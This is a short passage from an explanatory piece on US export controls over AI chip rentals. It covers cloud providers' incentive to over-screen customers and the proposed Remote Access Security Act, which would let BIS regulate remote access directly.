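Sellers have a commercial reason to be cautious, because wrongly accepting a customer risks a cloud company's supply of chips, while wrongly refusing one loses a single contract. Providers may find it easiest to avoid anyone who looks complicated to check, such as a company in Singapore with a Chinese founder and no connection to any restricted organisation. The founder might never learn why the provider declined, and the rule's case-by-case licensing wouldn't help if nobody was willing to apply for a licence.

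Congress may extend the government's powers further. The November rule covers rentals by regulating the export and transfer of chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill discussed by Avellar and Grunewald, would let BIS regulate remote access directly where it threatens national security or foreign policy. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more legislation was on the way, including this bill. If it passes, BIS will be able to attach conditions to the rental itself, and it will mostly be up to regulators to decide how large a rental must be to require an identity check.
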